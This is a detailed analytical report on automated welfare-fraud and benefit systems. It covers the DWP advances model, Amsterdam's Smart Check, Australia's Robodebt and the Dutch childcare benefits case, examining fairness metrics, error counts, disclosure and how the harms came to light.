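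The alternative to the model could be worse for most people. DWP says it previously required all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it would pay an advance. The model flags up to 4% of requests for a check that usually takes a day. Even if nearly all the flags are wrong, that is a much lighter burden than an appointment for everyone.

The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, which matters because people ask for advances when they can't wait for their first regular payment. The figure also leaves out honest people whom staff refused and who may have gone without the money. DWP already analyses payment times, so it could publish the wait that one in ten or one in a hundred people exceeded.

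DWP's other main safeguard is that a person makes every decision. The reviewers don't see a risk score, and DWP doesn't tell them that the model sent them the request. DWP also mixes in some low-risk requests so that reviewers can't assume every case is suspicious. This is much better than Michigan's arrangement, where staff applied the same decision rules as the software, and it makes a refusal at DWP stronger evidence that the flag was right.

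How well the blinding works depends on the mix of flagged and low-risk cases. If fraud controls have flagged nine in ten of the requests a caseworker sees, the caseworker will reasonably expect fraud without being told anything. DWP hasn't said what share of the cases reviewers see are low-risk, and the uncertainty about what "equal proportions" means makes it harder to guess.

DWP says the details it withholds could help people defraud it. This is a strong reason not to publish the model's inputs or threshold, since an organised group could adjust its requests to stay below the threshold. It is a weaker reason to withhold the hit rate, because knowing that 15% of flags are correct doesn't help anyone avoid a flag.

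DWP has a stronger reason to withhold the flag rate, because a fraudster who learns that the model flags only a small share of requests may be encouraged to try. But withholding the exact number now protects very little, because DWP's own ratios already show that the share is no more than about 4%.

### An assurance based on undisclosed data

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights of citizens of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway who can live in the UK under the Brexit agreements. It looked into reports that the model discriminated by nationality, and closed the matter without further action in August 2026. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA says it was satisfied that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model, and it concluded that the citizens it protects were at no increased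 risk of disadvantage.

The IMA visited DWP and saw data that isn't public, so its finding is stronger evidence than DWP's assurance alone. But some of the information was classified, and the IMA could describe it only in general terms. It also relied on DWP's published fairness assessment and register entry, which outsiders had already read.

A model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often, because other details that lead it to flag a claim may be more common among them. A short UK work history would be one example, although DWP hasn't disclosed whether the model uses it. The IMA's finding is therefore consistent with the figure of 2.27 for non-UK nationals.

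That figure is harder to reconcile with the conclusion about disadvantage. The IMA protects only some of the UK's foreign nationals, and the model may flag them less often than the others. Or the IMA may not regard a flag as a disadvantage if staff then approve the payment. DWP's ratio treats all non-UK nationals as one group, so an outsider can't tell.

Big Brother Watch, a critic of the model, wants DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias rather than check it confidentially. The published evidence supports that demand more strongly for older claimants than for foreign nationals, because the model flagged older people more often and was less often correct when it did. DWP accepts that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups, but considers it reasonable to keep using it during retraining.

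Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project questions whether the tool is proportionate. She told PublicTechnology, as Trendall reports, that DWP had justified it partly by the size of the fraud problem and the model's effectiveness, and the small savings cast doubt on that. Her objection doesn't depend on proving bias, because if the model saves under £1.7 million a year before costs, even modest harm to honest claimants could outweigh the benefit.

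In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP for almost exactly the missing numbers: how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and the rates by protected characteristic. DWP's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that it doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally correct, because an advance request isn't a benefit claim and a caseworker's check before payment may not count as an investigation. A question about "advance requests referred to staff" might have been harder to avoid.

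The wording will soon matter for many more people. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is testing another AI model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review. People under review must send documents showing that their existing payments are right, and Big Brother Watch expects the reviews to reach more than two million people by the end of the decade.

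## Error counts broken down by group

Outsiders have to use the ratios for the Universal Credit advances model to estimate how many of its flags were wrong. Amsterdam released actual counts for Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications. The city published the number of right flags, wrong flags and cases the model did not flag, separately for men and women, Dutch and non-Dutch citizens, and several other groups. Anyone can calculate every error rate from these counts, but people can still disagree about which rate shows unfair treatment.

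### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to select applications in the caseworker's place, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

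Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, published the fullest technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Guo and Geiger (2025) interviewed the model's builders and opponents for *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an MIT Technology Review article that the Pulitzer Center republished.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It sent applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation. The inputs didn't include gender, nationality or age, although *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for its developers, warns that inputs such as income can stand in for them.

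The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. It admitted that this label was open to interpretation, so the model could have learned any bias in past decisions, as could the one for Universal Credit advances.

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch citizens than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

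### One table, opposite verdicts

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

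The base rates follow from the second and third rows. The wrongly flagged share of the whole group is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people with nothing wrong in their case. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68 / 43.88 gives 40.3% with nothing wrong, so the base rate is 59.7%. The same sum for Dutch applicants gives a base rate of 47.0%. The rest of the table can then be filled in for 1,000 people from each group:

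| Outcome | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 354 | 209 |
| Wrong flags | 177 | 137 |
| Missed cases | 243 | 261 |
| Rightly left alone | 226 | 393 |

Critics and defenders of the model can both cite accurate statistics. Among applicants with nothing wrong, those who weren't Dutch were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so by that measure the model was, if anything, harder on them.

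The defender's argument depends more on the investigators' labels being correct. If one in ten of the 354 flags on non-Dutch applicants that investigators labelled right were in fact wrong, the false discovery rate for that group would be 40%, and the Dutch disadvantage would disappear.

Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so a base rate of 60% can't describe ordinary applicants. The base rates most likely come from people the city had already picked out for investigation, so they don't show that most non-Dutch applicants make serious errors.

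The city chose to equalise the second row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that this measured how the burden of needless investigations fell on each group, whereas the false discovery rate had more to do with efficiency. The choice is sensible, but it doesn't protect honest applicants equally. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rate would have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong.

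In October 2026, Dutch media published an internal analysis of fines issued by the national benefits agency UWV. The agency's board had held the analysis since December (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*). In the district that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44% of the files but received 74% of the fines (Joop, *Grove discriminatie bij UWV, cliënten vaker en zwaarder gestraft*). They received about 3.6 times as many fines per file as other people. This disparity is a good reason to investigate, but without error counts, the percentages don't show how many fines in either group were wrong.

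### What the impossibility theorem says

The same dispute had already arisen over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer replied that high-risk ratings were correct about as often for black defendants as for white ones.

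Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two findings fit together. The paper's equation rearranges the earlier formula for the hit rate, here called *h*, with the same base rate *p*, detection share *s* and false positive rate *f*:

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *h*) / *h*] × *s*.

If two groups have different base rates, a system with the same hit rate and the same share of missed cases in both groups must have different false positive rates, as long as its hit rate is above 0% and below 100%.

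People often replace the last condition, which appears in the paper's first version (Chouldechova, 2016), with "unless prediction is perfect", which is slightly wrong for flags. A system that flags only real cases, but misses half of them in each group, has a hit rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group. All three measures are then equal across groups, although prediction is imperfect.

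*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a separate theorem about three conditions for risk scores. A given score should mean the same probability of having the problem being predicted in every group. The average score among people who have the problem should be the same in every group, and so should the average among people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign.

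The first condition, called calibration, does not guarantee equal hit rates. Suppose that in both groups a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of the outcome and 0.9 means a 90% chance, and the system flags anyone above 0.56. The group with the larger share of 0.9 scores among its flagged members will have the higher hit rate. The first version of Chouldechova's paper treated calibration as a guarantee of equal hit rates, and the 2017 version corrected this.

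In Amsterdam, honest non-Dutch applicants were flagged 1.70 times as often as honest Dutch applicants. If the hit rate and the share of cases caught had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have produced a ratio of 1.67. The model could still be biased, because the base rates come from the same disputed labels.

Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorem when it writes that reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap in false discovery rates or in the share flagged. The theorem rules out equality on all three measures at once, but it doesn't imply that narrowing one gap always widens another. Suppose the city had cancelled 35% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. The model would then have flagged 34.6% of each group, and the gap in false positive rates would have shrunk from 18 percentage points to about 3. The false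 discovery rates would not have changed. This would be a poor policy, since it treats people differently by nationality and throws away correct flags, but it shows that the gap in false positive rates can shrink without widening either of the others.

Guo and Geiger similarly write that a system designed to be fair by one standard will inevitably violate others. This is true of some standards, but a system can meet the city's chosen standard and also have equal hit rates. If a model flags the same share of each group and has the same hit rate in each, it also wrongly flags the same share of each group, even if the base rates differ.

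### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tried to remove the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases labelled not worth investigating. The model therefore learned to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as less suspicious.

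This worked on the test data, where the model now wrongly flagged nearly the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did an existing bias against full-time parents, which the city had not checked for. Internal tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 of them according to Guo and Geiger, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The number of investigations rose, although the main purpose had been to reduce it, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved one. The bias had also shifted, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

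The 22% figure is hard to judge without the counts behind it. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants overall, it would have wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of applicants instead, chance would produce a gap of 22% or more only about one time in a hundred. Lighthouse Reports published the full tables, so readers can run this test on the real numbers.

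The city's team wanted another year to work on the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said they could not "definitely" say that it wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he was stopping it. (Another page by the same journalists, Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, dates the end to fall 2024, but the earlier date is better supported.)

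### A threshold set on the wrong mix of cases

Investigations rose because the training cases were ones that caseworkers had already picked out as suspicious. More than half of them had been worth investigating, a much larger share than among ordinary applications.

A score learned from the training cases is much too high for ordinary applications. If half the training cases were positive, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation, and they otherwise resemble the training cases, those odds must be multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93, which brings them to about 0.1 to 1. An application that just reached the threshold would then have had about a 9% chance of deserving investigation, not 56%. For the threshold to correspond to a 56% chance, the city would have needed to set it at about 0.94.

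The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, so the exact figures could be quite different. But the direction is clear, and Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and would have been easy to raise.

Raising it might not have fixed the bias, and the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city had adjusted the weights until the groups came out roughly equal on one set of cases, and a correction that suited those cases could easily be too large for ordinary applicants. Chance may also have contributed. The available results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

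### What the public register said

The city described Smart Check in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms in spring 2023, before the pilot. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use. It still contains the original claims but no pilot results.

| Subject | Register entry | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics | More likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens |
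| Finding cases | Better than a staff member | No better than caseworkers |
| Needless investigations | Less common | More investigations, with little change in the share that were justified |

The claims were reasonable when the city wrote them, because its tests supported them. The pilot also doesn't strictly disprove the claim about bias, which compares the model with caseworkers. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, and Lighthouse Reports says the city couldn't make a new comparison because the model had fully replaced them, though Guo and Geiger write that a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model. The pilot gave stronger evidence against the other two claims. A resident who reads only the register would conclude that the city retired a fairer and more accurate system for no apparent reason.

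The welfare department's other figures didn't reveal the problem either. In a letter to the council drafted in 2024, the City of Amsterdam reported that welfare applicants had given its service an average mark of 8.0 in 2023, the year of the pilot. It had recorded 301 complaints about treatment in three years, and since 2020 only four that mentioned discrimination in the subject line. Staff didn't sort treatment complaints into narrower categories. Even a perfect complaints system would probably have missed this bias, because an applicant can't tell from their own case whether the model wrongly flags women more often than men.

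### An outside audit through totals

Lighthouse Reports asked for the model's code and documents in January 2023. The city sent them immediately, but European data protection law prevented it from releasing individual applicants' records. So the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. The totals divided applicants in eight ways, based on gender, citizenship, parenthood and age. They covered the training data, the consequence-free test and the pilot, and included versions from before and after reweighting.

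*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency, finds comparatively few independent evaluations of systems that public bodies actually use.

The method depends on trusting the agency. The city could have returned wrong or invented numbers, although the journalists saw no sign of this and the results largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. Outsiders can partly check the numbers, because the counts of right and wrong flags for men and women should add up to the same totals as the counts for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens. This check would catch careless errors but not a consistent fabrication.

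The city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

Totals also can't show whether a label was right. An auditor with the files could read 50 applications marked "wrong flag" and 50 marked "right flag" to see whether they agreed with the investigators. Totals are also limited to the comparisons someone asked the city to run. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women, which separate tables for gender and citizenship can't show.

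### Did the process work?

One reading is that this is how a public system should be tested. The city looked for bias before anyone could be harmed, measured its own caseworkers, ran a short pilot, and stopped when the results were bad. The model processed about 1,600 people, while Michigan later had to review tens of thousands of fraud findings.

The evidence supports this reading fairly well, but it suggests that measurement mattered more than disclosure. The city's own group figures led it to stop a year and a half before the journalists published theirs. Disclosure probably helped indirectly, because an official who expected the figures to stay secret would have had less criticism to fear. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm and that parties would rightly have criticised him.

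On the opposing reading, the standard advice is inadequate, because the city followed nearly all of it and still produced an unfair system. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amnesty International goes further and wants to ban governments from using such risk profiling (Van Trigt, 2026, in *Amnesty International*).

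Narayanan (2025) argues more generally, in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, that developers should use fairness measures as diagnostics that can reveal a discriminatory process, not as targets. In Amsterdam, for example, the measures were very useful for finding the bias, but tuning the model to equalise one of them gave the city confidence that the pilot results didn't support. Narayanan also argues that a system with no group disparities can still be unjust, for instance if people can't contest its decisions, and error counts wouldn't show that.

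The pilot is weaker evidence that no such model could work, because it tested only one model, for three months, with a threshold that was plainly wrong. The impossibility theorem doesn't settle the question either, since it applies to caseworkers as much as to software.

Stopping the pilot also sent applicants back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that these caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch citizens, the same groups the pilot had wrongly flagged more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called stopping it "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when Guo and Geiger wrote.

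## How harms came to light and how long it took

Amsterdam found the bias in Smart Check within months because its staff were looking for it. Australia's government ran the Robodebt scheme for more than four years and counted every wrong debt it collected as money saved. It ended the scheme only after people with debts had gone to court. Much of what is known about Robodebt comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel witnesses and demand documents.

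"Robodebt" is the common name for several programs that searched for past overpayments of benefits. Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest compensation settlement, describes how they worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, and anyone who didn't supply enough information got a debt. The government collected these debts from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

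Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It later admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on income averaging.

### How averaging creates a debt

Deanna Amato worked full time for the first half of an Australian financial year, which starts in July. She then stopped to study, and claimed the student benefit Austudy only for the second half. According to her evidence to the Commission, quoted in Austaxpolicy, the department averaged her wages over the whole year.

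An example with invented figures shows how this produces a debt. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and nothing from January to June. The benefit is A$430 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$400.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
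| Benefit paid | Not claimed | A$430 |
| Benefit due on real income | Not claimed | A$430 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | A$130 |

The student received the right amount. But on the averaged income, each of the 13 payments after December looks A$300 too high, which adds up to a debt of A$3,900. Averaging also understates the student's income before December, but that doesn't reduce the debt because they weren't claiming then.

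For someone who claims all year, averaging can overstate or understate the debt. Under the same invented rules, a casual worker who earns A$2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next is due A$430 for the two fortnights. Averaging gives A$260, which creates a false debt of A$170. If the worker earns A$800 and then nothing, the correct amount is A$660, but averaging gives A$860 and would hide a real overpayment of up to A$200. Michigan's MiDAS had the same flaw, although it spread wages over a quarter instead of a year.

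### How few people had a steady income

For the Commission, Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, tested the assumption behind averaging. He used government records from 2010–11 to 2018–19 on five benefits, which covered around 91% of the people whose income the department reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

Among people with income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year. The share was around 5% for Austudy and for Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of people with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

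Many people also claimed for only part of the year, as Amato did. Nearly 1.2 million people received Newstart at some point in 2015–16, but only about 783,000 were on it at the start of that year, so about a third joined later.

These percentages show that the method was unsuitable for nearly everyone with earnings, but they don't measure how many of the debts were wrong. Someone with an unsteady income may have been overpaid, and averaging may have produced roughly the right amount by chance.

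The government could have done much of this analysis before the scheme started, since the records go back to 2010–11. Official labour statistics for 2014 already showed that pay varied from one pay period to the next for about 53% of casual workers. Whiteford wrote publicly about averaging in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

### What the public was told and what officials knew

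The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. The table draws mainly on the passages of the Commission's report that Beach quotes.

| Date | Public information | Known inside government |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | No announcement yet | Social Services lawyers warn that averaging may not fit the law. Policy advisers warn that the debts may be wrong |
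| February–March 2015 | No announcement yet | Ministers receive advice that the plan would need new legislation. The Cabinet proposal then leaves out averaging and says no legislation is needed |
| May 2015 | Budget package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching | The 2014 advice still stands |
| End of 2016 to early 2017 | Heavy public criticism | The scheme's unfairness and probable illegality are apparent, in the Commission's view |
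| 2018 | The department tells a senator that 2,030 people died after receiving an income letter | The department has no record of the causes of death |
| November 2019 | Government stops raising debts solely on averaged income | Tribunal members have rejected averaging in numerous cases |

The total value of debts raised would have been a poor warning sign. The government eventually claimed A$1.763 billion, slightly more than the A$1.7 billion it had expected to save, so an outsider could easily have concluded that the scheme was on target. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the forecast included other measures and a debt saves nothing until someone pays it. The forecast was also weak. The Commission devoted part of its report to the "unreality" of the projected savings and recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such estimates.

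The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, or 88% of those with a debt. This high rate also didn't show that people agreed they owed the money, since the government could take it from their benefits or tax refunds. Disputing a debt was hard because the scheme went back as far as 2010–11. Some people had to find payslips from years earlier, and letters presumably went to some old addresses. Someone who never saw the letter would have ended up with a debt, just like someone who had been overpaid and didn't respond.

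People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first tier struck down averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling settled one person's debt but didn't oblige the department to calculate the next one differently. First-tier rulings generally weren't public, so other claimants couldn't learn from them or cite them. The department could therefore keep using the method despite repeated losses. Private settlements have much the same effect. The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-tier rulings that decide important legal points and making sure senior officials see them.

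Warnings from inside government were even less visible. The Cabinet proposal stated that the new approach wouldn't change how officials assessed income. The Commission called this claim false. Two of the Commission's recommendations deal with legal advice left in draft. Departments would have three months to finalise a draft or record why they had decided not to. The Commission also called for better ways for front-line staff to report problems to managers.

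Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services from February 2016, answered public criticism with a media strategy that used information about individual benefit recipients. The Commission found that this discouraged criticism and undermined the credibility of complaints. Because people had reason to fear speaking up, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that few were harmed. Beach notes the Commission's finding that a report by the Ombudsman, the independent complaints watchdog, had been "procured by deception" involving the Department of Social Services.

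A test case that Amato brought in 2019 led the government to concede that the scheme was unlawful. That November, other claimants filed a class action, and the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

### Refunds and two settlements

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million, on top of the refunds. The claimants' lawyers had agreed to it without seeing many of the thousands of documents that the Commission later made public. Those documents supported a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

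In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. It includes A$475 million for compensation, more than four times the entire first settlement, which suggests that the missing documents mattered a great deal.

People can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving further loss if they lost money to a debt based wholly on averaging, or if the government recalculated their debt properly and found it had taken too much. People who had paid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show some loss. Some people with unlawful debts had therefore been overpaid, so 433,000 is not the number of people who owed nothing. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment instead.

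About 125,000 claimants had registered (The New Daily, 2026), at most 29% of the people with a debt. Those who didn't register get nothing. One objector warned the court that many people wouldn't realise they had to register, because the first settlement had not required it. A count of people compensated will therefore understate the number harmed, as it did in Michigan and at HMRC.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and payments based on individual assessments from mid-2028, 13 years after the pilot began.

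Estimates of the total cost depend on what they include. Eureka Street reported after the Commission's findings that the scheme had cost the government A$565.2 million instead of raising A$1.7 billion. The New Daily now puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The second figure appears to be the sum of the A$1.763 billion in debts and the two settlements, which is A$2.42 billion. If so, it includes about A$1 billion that the government claimed but never collected.

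### The 2,030 deaths

Social media posts often say Robodebt killed more than 2,000 people. McCutchan, in *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, traces the number to the department's 2018 answer to Senator Rachel Siewert. Between July 2016 and October 2018, 2,030 people died after receiving a letter about a difference between their tax records and the income they had reported. The letter asked them to confirm or update their income and wasn't a debt notice. Of those who went on to receive a debt notice, 812 died.

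The department sent 925,000 of these letters, and in any group that large some people will die for unrelated reasons. The useful comparison is with

expected deaths = people × average years observed × usual death rate.

If the department sent the letters evenly over those 28 months, to a different person each time, it observed people for 14 months on average. The 2,030 deaths then amount to about 1.9 per 1,000 people a year. That is about 410 more deaths than expected if similar people normally died at a rate of 1.5 per 1,000 a year, but about 670 fewer if the usual rate was 2.5.

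Finding the right comparison group is difficult. The general population is unsuitable because people on benefits tend to be in poorer health. Other benefit recipients may also be unsuitable, because everyone who got a letter had recently earned money and so may have been healthier than the average recipient. The department classed 663 of those who died as vulnerable, for reasons such as homelessness, domestic violence or mental illness. The scheme therefore reached people at high risk, but the figure doesn't show how many of them would have died anyway.

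Even a perfect comparison might not reveal several dozen deaths caused by the scheme, because a count of around 2,000 varies by about 90 in either direction through chance alone. But comparing the count with the national total can help to rule out the most extreme claim, that the scheme caused all of these deaths. Jane Pirkis, who directs a mental health research centre at the University of Melbourne, estimated that there were about 6,500 suicides in Australia over the period. She thought it unlikely that Robodebt had caused nearly a third of them.

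The Commission relied on evidence about individuals instead. Two mothers testified about the part the scheme had played in the suicides of their sons, who were 28 and 22. The Commission knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter sent in 2017. BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the Commission found at least three known suicides and was confident there had been others. The Commission doubted that anyone could reliably collect a total.

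Individual deaths could still have served as a warning. AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports the Commission's finding that each death may have prompted a review of that person's case, but none led either department to examine the whole scheme. The 2026 settlement recognises such deaths for the first time. People close to someone who died can claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

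### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents paid the rest of the bill. A parent who couldn't prove they had paid their full share could lose the entire year's benefit. For example, childcare might cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000. If the parent could prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, the authority would demand back all €10,000 because of the unproven €500.

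The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed against it were likely to lose. A low reversal rate would have made the authority's decisions look sound, when the court was applying the same harsh rule. The total amount reclaimed could not have revealed the problem either, because a parent who had cheated and a parent who had lost a receipt could owe the same sum.

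From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select applications for staff to check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the country's data protection authority ruled that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which made them ineligible for an ordinary repayment plan.

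In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly in one large fraud investigation and should compensate the parents. The memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the office's treatment of 232 families in that investigation. The parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten exposed the wider scandal. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

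By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims, almost 190 times as many as the Ombudsman's 232 families. The figure comes from the government's answers to parliament, reproduced in berthub.eu's *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400.

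The compensation scheme has also made many errors. A quick first check wrongly rejected 14,805 parents whom officials recognised as victims after a full assessment. That is about a third of all recognised victims, so an early count would have been far too low. Courts have imposed 17,937 decision deadlines on the compensation office, which missed 14,083 of them. Yet parents gave the full assessment an average mark of 7.1, further evidence that a decent satisfaction score can accompany serious delays.

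By the end of 2025, the operation had cost about €6.9 billion of its €11.3 billion total budget, including just over €1.7 billion in basic compensation. The government aims to finish paying by the end of 2027, but in September the foundation that handles most claims for additional damage was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675 (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). Palmen told parliament in October that a year's delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026).

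### What exposed other systems

Robodebt and the Dutch case are famous partly because they were so large. For a broader sample, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples and searched press reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They then studied 12 of the systems in depth, partly using 23 interviews.

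Public bodies dropped 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The remaining 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, so they offer little evidence of how harm comes to light.

The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each decision, which is why the numbers add up to more than 61.

| Factor | Systems |
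|---|---|
| Agency doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

Agencies' published statistics are not on this list as a separate cause, though they may have contributed to some of the press investigations or official reviews. Agencies often acted on their own doubts about whether a system worked, so internal figures may have mattered more than published ones.

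The pattern is clearer among the 31 systems that were cancelled after they were already in use. Critical press coverage preceded 17 of those cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge led to 18. The press often revealed that a system existed. However, "legal action" is a broad category, and nine of its 19 cases were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing rather than lawsuits by people over wrong decisions.

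Gules-Guctas's study of 71 US court dockets can't be used to rank these routes, because it only included cases that reached court. Gules-Guctas concludes that the errors are neither isolated nor purely technical, and that agencies need joint legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of repairs after the damage. Robodebt fits that conclusion, because the department's calculations worked as intended but the method was unlawful.

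### How long the main cases took

The dates in the table below are approximate because warnings and admissions often came in stages. The admission date is when the responsible authority reversed decisions on a large scale, stopped the practice, or accepted responsibility.

| System | Start | First outside warning | Official admission | Start to admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's MiDAS | October 2013 | Spring 2014, appeal rulings | January 2017 | Over 3 years |
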